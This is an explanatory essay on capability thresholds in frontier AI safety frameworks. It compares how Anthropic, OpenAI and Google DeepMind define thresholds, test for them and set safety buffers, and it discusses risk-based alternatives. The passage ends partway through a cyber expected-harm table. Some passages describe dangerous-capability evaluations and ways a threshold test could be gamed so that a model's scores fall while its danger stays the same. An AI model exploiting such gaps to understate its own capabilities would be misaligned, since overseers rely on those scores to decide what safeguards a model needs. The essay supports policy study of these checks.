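# Capability thresholds as safety criteria for frontier AI, and their moral and practical limits

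## What a capability threshold is and how it is meant to keep AI safe

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a dangerous field, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, that an AI developer defines in writing in advance. The developer says it will add safeguards, restrict release or stop if a model reaches that level. Developers apply these thresholds to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and publish them in safety frameworks. These are policies on which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all have frameworks with thresholds of some kind, and California and the European Union now expect the largest developers to define them.

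Under a capability threshold, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these pledges "if-then commitments" and treats them as a key part of safety frameworks.

### One threshold, from threat scenario to release

Biological weapons are a good example because nearly every framework covers them and one developer has published the whole sequence for a recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes one model that the company released in two forms. Both have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but different safeguards.

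Setting a capability threshold starts with a threat scenario, such as someone with a science degree but no experience of weapons work trying to make and release a known pathogen. Anthropic describes this work as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive and prone to failure, so today such a person would probably get stuck. The developer then has to work out what a model would need to be able to do for that person to succeed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published by the non-profit frontier model evaluator METR, reproduces Google DeepMind's explanation of its own method. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then determines the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause harm by one of them.

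The result is a written threshold. A model reaches Anthropic's, called CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI has a similar threshold for help to novices.

Nobody can test for this directly, since that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon, so developers use substitutes. The closest is an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran with groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy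 Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Even this trial assessed only written plans, not whether they would work in a laboratory.

Automated tests cost less but measure the danger less directly. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used two long tasks in which the model designs the process of acquiring a pathogen from end to end, a set of virology questions with images, and a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past synthetic DNA sellers' screening. Where refusals would have lowered the score, the company tested an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse, because this stage measures what the model can do. What it will agree to do is assessed later.

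The scores were mixed. On the two long tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. On the virology questions it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On the DNA test it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, while Anthropic had set its lower level of concern at ten out of ten. Anthropic doubts that the DNA test is a meaningful proxy for whether the designs would work biologically, and plans to retire it.

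No rule determines from these numbers whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" it, said that full confidence was difficult to reach, and treated the model as if it had crossed. The company had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it first put the matching safeguards in place, for Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model required them, but it could not rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) left the company free to remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. Several other developers made "cannot rule out" announcements or reported early warnings during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In practice, developers often apply a threshold's safeguards because they are unsure about a model,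 before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

The next step is to add safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance that a capability leads to harm. For this threshold, Anthropic lists software that screens conversations as they happen, controls on who can be exempted from screening, rewards for people who report weaknesses, a rapid response to jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards), and security against theft of the weights. With these in place, the company assessed the remaining catastrophic risk in this category as "low, but still not negligible". It then released Fable 5.1 to the public and gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser biology safeguards.

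A threshold can control more than a model's release. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. These earlier safeguards matter because staff can use a model inside the company, and thieves can steal it, long before the public hears of it.

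Anthropic says it may spend less time checking whether a new model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. This is a sensible use of effort if the safeguards work. But the threshold then no longer triggers anything, and the safety argument depends mainly on the safeguards.

### Four kinds of limit

A developer or a government can set a threshold on compute, capability, outcomes or risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes these four types in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They differ in what people can measure and in how far that is from the harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

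A compute threshold is a limit stated as the amount of computation used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reporting above 10²⁶. A developer can count these operations, often before training starts. But the count measures the risk of harm only indirectly, because it is used to estimate capability, which is then used to estimate risk. It becomes a less reliable guide to capability as algorithms improve and smaller training runs produce equally capable models. The Frontier Model Forum regards compute as at best an initial filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

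CB-1 is a capability threshold. Anthropic directly observes a model's performance on tests, infers its capability from the results, and uses that capability as a proxy for risk. This proxy doesn't account for how many people would try to misuse the model, whether they could get access to it, or what would stop them outside the company.

An outcome threshold starts with the event to be avoided. Meta's framework lists outcomes such as the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low and moderate skill. Meta then describes threat scenarios that could produce each outcome and assesses how far a model would *uniquely* enable one of them. A model does not count if it only enables what people can already do with existing tools. Evaluators still measure test performance, using tasks built around the scenario, and also judge what would be possible without the model.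 They use both as proxies for the chance that the outcome will occur.

A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, using empirical data and well-understood failure modes. A version for AI might cap the yearly chance that a model contributes to an attack that kills more than a thousand people. This is the only one of the four limits that is defined by harm itself. It is also the only one that can't be measured directly, because any figure would depend on assumptions about attackers, attempts and success rates for events with almost no precedent.

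There is a trade-off between how easily something can be measured and how much we care about it. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that capability thresholds are an effective compromise, since they are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than compute is. That position is reasonable, but the Forum is the trade body of companies that had mostly chosen capability thresholds already.

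The categories also overlap, and the choice between them can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the cyberattack thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. OpenAI's High level depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help would produce additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible harms. The same model can therefore be over OpenAI's threshold and under Google DeepMind's even if both companies tested it correctly.

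### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When a company says that a model is fit for release under its safety framework, a listener may hear any of three things:

- the model is below the threshold;
- the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, is acceptable;
- the decision to train, use or release the model is morally permissible.

None of these follows from another without extra premises. Developers usually get from capability to risk by presumption. Pistillo (2025) writes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that they use capability levels as a proxy for risk, and presume that beyond certain levels the risk is unacceptable unless protective measures are in place. To conclude that a model's risk is acceptable because it tests below every threshold, one has to assume that the tests found what the model can really do, that the developer set the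 thresholds in the right places, and that no serious harm lies outside the fields they cover. If any of these assumptions is false, a model can test below every threshold and still be too dangerous.

Crossing a threshold also does not necessarily mean that the risk is high. Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 as over the CB-1 line but still judges the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons to be low because of its safeguards. Frameworks are designed to allow for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as common practice to test capabilities before safeguards are applied and then, separately, to either analyse the residual risk or make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

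Calling a risk acceptable requires a standard as well as an estimate of the risk, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that setting that standard involves difficult discussions of "normative tradeoffs". Even if everyone agreed on the standard and the model met it, the company might not be justified in going ahead. The people exposed to the risk may have had no say in it, the benefits may go to others, or there may be a safer way to get them. Someone might also defend releasing a model that fails the standard by arguing that holding it back would leave the field to a more careless rival. People who object to thresholds are usually objecting to the risk estimate, the standard or the decision to go ahead in particular, and defending a different step doesn't answer their objection.

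### From company policy to law

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic (2023) adopted the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September that year. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The documents change often. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 and by late May had reached version 3.3, which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

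Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to proceed only if it assesses that residual risks would stay below them. In the extreme, the companies undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

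This wording places the limit on the risk that remains after safeguards. Yet the same text lets companies define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, and most chose capabilities. Screening and access controls reduce the risk from a model without changing its underlying ability, so "residual risk below the threshold" has no literal meaning for a capability threshold until somebody specifies how much risk the capability carries. At the close of the summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds of their own, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

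METR's latest count, from December 2025, covers twelve published frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI have thresholds and conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, and NVIDIA has conditions for halting development but no capability thresholds. Six frameworks appear on all three of METR's lists: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR counted what the documents contain, not what the companies do, and it used the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the 2026 rewrite.

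Legislators have mostly required thresholds without setting them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues explain that both this law and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. California's legislators thus defined how severe the harm must be but let each developer decide which capabilities could cause it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is slightly more specific about method. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, and may also include estimates of risk or the model's propensities.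 The model must not yet have reached at least one of these tiers.

California may soon take this choice away from developers. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommendations for the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state could also order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. These are still proposals, and whether the existing laws can be enforced is a separate question.

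## The case for capability thresholds as advance commitments

It is easier for a company to set a strict capability threshold before it trains a model than after. Once the model is trained, the company has paid for the training, customers are waiting, competitors may have released something similar, and a strict threshold could delay the launch. If the company publishes its threshold early, it can still change it later, but outsiders can see the change and ask for a reason.

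Anthropic's account of its own experience offers some support for this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and counts the pressure the policy created to do such work anyway as one of its successes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the original version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, but loosened that promise in its 2026 rewrite.

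A company can also decide in advance when it will make exceptions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Setting these conditions in advance is better than inventing an exception the week before a launch, because outsiders can ask whether OpenAI met them. However, a careless competitor can still weaken the commitment.

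### Agreeing on a response without agreeing on the odds

Holden Karnofsky makes the fullest public argument for if-then commitments in papers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he uses "tripwire" to mean a capability that triggers such a commitment.

People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still accept an if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, describes two reactions to the immaturity of AI risk management. Some people want to delay AI development until risk management can provide high assurance, and others want to delay regulation while development continues. He thinks mature risk management could take decades, which makes both positions less attractive. Under an if-then commitment, development can continue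 while the dangerous capability is absent, and the costly protections become compulsory when it appears.

Two advisers can support the same commitment even if they disagree about how likely a model is to reach the threshold. Suppose the protections would cost a company $100 million, but only if a model reached the threshold. One adviser thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of that in the next few years, and the other thinks there is an 80 per cent chance. The sceptic expects the commitment to cost 0.02 × $100 million, or $2 million. The worried adviser expects it to cost $80 million but also thinks the company will probably need the protection.

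This works well when people disagree about whether a capability will appear, but less well when they disagree about what would happen next. Someone might expect models to give novices excellent advice on biological weapons and still think that few novices could use it, because they would lack a laboratory and materials. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) makes a similar point, that information alone may not be enough to overcome these practical barriers. A person who holds this view has reason to reject the protections even if the capability appears. The cost to the sceptic may also be higher than $2 million, since developers often add safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

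The other advantage Karnofsky sees is that developers can start now, without first estimating the probability of harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quantifies the risks of a power plant, but it deals with a limited set of events that could damage the reactor core. Karnofsky feared that good estimates for AI might be impossible until clearly dangerous systems existed, when the risk might already be significant.

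He therefore compares if-then commitments to a "minimum viable product", an early version that a technology company releases to find its faults and improve it. On this view, critics should judge a framework less by its rigour than by how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions it lists. That is a reasonable standard for a new field, but it conflicts with the argument from temptation, because a company that often revises its thresholds has more chances to move one that has become inconvenient. Outsiders would need to know why each threshold moved as well as how often.

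### How to choose a threshold and test for it

Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a good tripwire:

- A model with the capability would, if a developer deployed it widely without special protections, pose a plausible risk to society beyond those it already faces.
- Reducing that risk to a low level could require difficult protections. If the protections are easy, there is little need for a commitment.
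- The potential damage is very high. He looks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a decisive test.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

Using these criteria, he sketches six tripwires. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, where a model could advise a non-expert or help a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging weapons. Two cover cyberattacks, where a model could greatly strengthen a moderately resourced state's operations or greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new vulnerabilities. The last two are making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

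Developers who use similar criteria don't always set thresholds for the same risks. OpenAI sets them only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. In 2025 it moved persuasion out of its framework and into its other policies, but Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

After choosing a tripwire, the developer needs a test to determine whether a model has reached it. Karnofsky uses the term *limit eval* for the hardest test that could in principle inform that decision. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as producing a weapon. This test would be slow and expensive to run, but passing it would come close to demonstrating the capability.

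Most tests have to be simpler to run than the limit eval, so the developer designs some that are also easier to pass. If every model that could pass the limit eval could also pass a certain easier test, then a model that fails the easier test is below the threshold. Passing it doesn't show that a model has reached the threshold, because a model may answer written questions about viruses and still be unable to guide an amateur through laboratory work. But once models start passing the easier test, it can no longer rule out that they have reached the threshold.

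Karnofsky warned in 2024 that this might happen, because most tests then were much easier than anything a model would need to do to pose a catastrophic risk. It has now happened with at least one kind of test. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the average of human experts on Anthropic's virology questions. A low score would have been reassuring, but a high one doesn't show how much the model could help a novice in practice. Karnofsky thought limit evals would be a useful backstop in this situation.

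### The margin below the threshold

A developer also needs warning before a model reaches the threshold, because it tests models only at intervals and needs time to build safeguards. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels, its main capability thresholds. An alert threshold is meant to identify a model that might reach the critical level before the company next fully assesses it. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer.

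Suppose the capability corresponds to a score of 80 on some test. Scores rise by 5 points a month and the developer tests every three months, so a model could gain 15 points between assessments. The developer adds another 10 points to this buffer because attackers may get more out of the model than its own testers do. The alert level should be no higher than 80 − (5 × 3 + 10) = 55. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the developer must lower the alert level to 40 or start testing every six weeks. Google DeepMind mentions both adjusting the alert thresholds and testing more often as remedies for a buffer that has become too small.

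Real thresholds rarely correspond to a score, which makes the margin hard to calculate. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one field to establish this buffer and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had used observation and rough predictions instead. The company considered the danger minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

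When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If it decides that the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the first estimate was too cautious, but it also lets the company raise a threshold after a model has reached it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework, is positive about the latest changes overall but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

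### What the leading thresholds require

The table below compares the thresholds of three leading developers in the fields that all or most of them cover. OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of its framework (April 2025). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the framework was being rewritten, but OpenAI still applied its Critical level to a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. Google DeepMind's biology and cyber wording comes from version 3.0 (September 2025), and its description of AI research from version 3.1 (April 2026). Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds for biology and cyber are also reproduced by METR and by Anterola and colleagues.

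| Developer and level | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | General definition of High: could amplify existing pathways to severe harm |
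| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, with tools and equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | Finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | General definition of Critical: could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm |
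| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale | Capabilities that may, if not properly managed, reduce society's ability to manage AI risks |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2: lets a well-resourced team do without the scarce world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to develop and deploy novel weapons | None | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

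Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies differ most obviously on cyber capabilities. Anterola and colleagues explain that Anthropic described a possible cyber threshold in an earlier version of its policy, never decided where to set it, and dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic still tests cyber capabilities but has not committed to applying safeguards in response to any result. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, and announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that a model had reached the Critical one for the first time. If Anthropic trained an equally capable model, no cyber threshold in its policy would apply.

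The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon and Meta compare their models with what is currently available. That baseline moves, so ten developers could each release a model only slightly more helpful than the last, and none would cross a threshold even if the total increase were large. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A fixed baseline prevents risk creep, so it suits an advance commitment better, but the Forum is concerned that it could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

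Anthropic's threshold for AI research is numerical. It is met if a model can replace the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles. To illustrate the second test, the company supposes that a normal year brings three times as much training compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Even with these numbers, the company must judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the acceleration.

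In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which cover significant risks that may appear below its critical levels. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to AI research and misalignment, and require proportionately lighter measures.

### Thresholds set as test scores

A developer could remove most of the judgement by promising to act when a model exceeds a certain score on a named benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks. An outsider with access to the model and the test could then check whether the developer had kept its promise. METR identifies xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Magic (a developer of AI coding models) as the two companies that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

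Neither xAI nor Magic relies on numbers alone. xAI describes quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize" but does not promise to use. Magic describes dangerous capabilities in words, such as enabling a non-expert to synthesise a viable pandemic agent, and calls these levels illustrative. It promises to develop detailed tests for them before it deploys frontier coding models.

A company with several tests must also decide in advance how to combine them. Mythos 5.1's biology scores were mixed, so the model would cross the threshold under a rule that requires only one high score, but not under a rule that requires high scores on every test. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum prefers an overall assessment to such rules because it considers a single test unlikely to be conclusive, but it says it remains unclear which combination of evidence should be enough.

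### Is an exact line arbitrary?

One can object to any exact threshold that nothing important changes there. If a model that scores 81 is dangerous, a model that scores 79 is not safe just because it falls below a threshold of 80. Karnofsky's figures of $10 billion and $100 billion are round numbers, and he could have defended others.

Defenders of capability thresholds usually answer the charge that they are arbitrary by comparing them to speed limits. Nobody can show that 50 kilometres an hour is safe and 51 is not, yet drivers can obey the limit, police can check it and pedestrians can rely on it. If each driver decided what speed was reasonable, some would decide badly and it would be harder to prove them wrong. With a known threshold, a company's engineers likewise know which safeguards to build before they need them. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a concrete trigger helps developers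 avoid investing in safeguards too early or adding them too late.

I think this defence of exactness is sound, but it doesn't show that a particular threshold is in roughly the right place.

Road authorities can use long records of crashes to set speed limits, but an AI developer may badly misjudge how much help a novice needs. Most AI developers also still choose their own thresholds, unlike drivers, who don't set their own speed limits. And an exact line can encourage a company to treat a model just below it as harmless. Alert thresholds and several tiers of capability reduce this problem, because safeguards then increase in stages.

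### Who decides what counts as "significant"?

Most thresholds are too vague. The Frontier Model Forum compared the biology thresholds of six companies in May 2025 and found that all of them used a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" to describe how much help a model must give to cross the threshold. It concedes that developers must therefore use their own judgement about how much help is acceptable, and that this makes companies harder to compare. A company under pressure to release a model could leave its threshold unchanged and conclude that the model's help was not significant.

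More concrete wording makes this harder. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold concerns working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, and a company can count exploits. In CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. People can still argue about "many" and "hardened", but results like these leave less to argue about than a novice's written plan does.

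A developer can go further and name the test in advance. It might say that a model gives significant help if, in an uplift trial, at least half of the novices with the model complete a harmless stand-in for weapons work and at most a tenth of those without it do. Anyone who saw the results could then tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Setting a threshold in advance makes the test score a target, and by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but here they would benefit from low ones. A developer could remove the specific facts that a test covers and leave the model just as able to help with a weapon. Scores can also become misleading without bad faith. Staff who know that the launch depends on one test may work hardest on the weaknesses it reveals,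 in which case the score will fall further than the danger does.

Named tests also become outdated. Anthropic's policy once specified placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy, but the company then used an updated evaluation that it considered stronger evidence. It later acknowledged that, on one reading, it should have changed the policy first. By July 2026, the company was saying that it could not say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations would decide whether a model had passed a threshold.

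Limit evals offer a partial solution. A developer could commit publicly to the hardest test and keep changing the cheaper ones. It is hard for a model to do badly on a realistic end-to-end task while keeping the ability that the task measures, so the score is less likely to misrepresent the danger. But these tests are expensive, and a company that rarely runs its decisive test will still base most decisions on proxies and judgement.

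Vagueness affects the safeguards as well. OpenAI promises protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the company doesn't specify a level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Even if OpenAI named a test for the capability, it would still have to say in advance what evidence would show that its safeguards were good enough.

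Anthropic has tried a simpler trigger, which is whether a new model is clearly more capable than an earlier one. By February 2026 it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for AI research, and it described the necessary assessments as "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had determined that the model was below the threshold. Comparing two models is easier than deciding whether one could do a researcher's job. The comparison reveals little about how dangerous the new model is, but it makes it harder for the company to avoid the work it promised.

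## The case for stating thresholds as levels of risk

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, which is only a proxy for the harm it might cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore argues that developers and regulators should first decide how much harm is too much. Its example is a rule that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

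A developer that sets a capability threshold without first estimating the risk can make it too strict or too lenient. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may be unable to get the model or society may have improved its defences. A threshold can also be too lenient, because a capability that seems minor can do a lot of damage if millions of people use it.

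Risk thresholds also express different dangers in the same unit. Suppose a company's biology threshold allows models that add one expected death a year, and its cyber threshold allows models that add a hundred. The company is probably spending too little on cyber safeguards, but it can't see this by comparing two descriptions of capabilities. Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates would reveal the mismatch even without a threshold. A threshold adds an obligation to act on the estimates, and it sets the acceptable level before anyone estimates the next model's risk.

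### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues would keep capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set them. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they would use compute thresholds to select which models to examine and capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, because compute and capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

A developer would start by choosing a risk threshold. It would then build a risk model, which describes the ways a capability could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. Suppose the developer will accept an added chance of 1 in 1,000 a year that someone carries out a biological attack with mass casualties. It estimates that a model that can help novices with half the work adds a chance of 1 in 5,000, and a model that can help them with all of it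 adds 1 in 200. The capability threshold should be somewhere between those two levels of capability, and safeguards for the more capable model must reduce the added chance at least fivefold.

Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds is too lax and keep it anyway, because the capability is very beneficial or because it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. This is a big exception, since the risk threshold is supposed to prevent motivated reasoning about acceptable risk, and a company that wants to release a model can usually find some reason to distrust the estimate.

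They suggest consequences that would make the threshold harder to ignore. If the estimated risk exceeded it, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. The company might also have to run further tests with outside evaluators.

### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

Other industries already use numerical risk thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues collect several. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Many industries that use two limits like this require companies to make any risk between them "as low as reasonably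 practicable". A company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Engineers can check the aviation limit by calculating the chance of a rare accident from the rates of more common failures. Waiting for accidents would be impractical, since one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. If a plane can fly safely with either of two independent systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in any given hour is 1 in 10 billion. Engineers can observe the failure rates of the parts, but the result would be wrong if the two systems were not independent.

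The nuclear industry developed this method on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The study used fault trees, which start with an accident and work backwards to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which start with one failure and work forwards to its possible outcomes. Both techniques assume that engineers can identify most of the ways a system could fail. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly, because the models operate in open-ended environments, their reasoning is opaque and errors in their outputs can be hard to detect. Estimates of misuse risk also depend on attackers, who look for ways around safeguards and change methods when one stops working.

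Regulators with good failure data still have to decide how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

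Regulators also disagree about whether one large accident is worse than many small ones. The Dutch nuclear limit is a probability of 10⁻⁵/N² a year for an accident that kills 10 × N people. This allows a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. The larger accident kills a hundred times as many people but must be ten thousand times less likely, so its limit on expected deaths is a hundred times stricter. Under a simple sum of expected harm, a thousand accidents with one death each would count the same as one accident with a thousand deaths.

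### An expected-harm calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues show what such a sum could look like for AI. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the result with AI and the result without it:

added harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

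They add this up over all types of attack and multiply the total by a factor that depends on how openly the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's online service.

For the harm without AI, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten types of attack, then estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add if it were available to the public. The table below shows three of the ten types.

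| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware and network takeover at large organisations | 50,000 | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |

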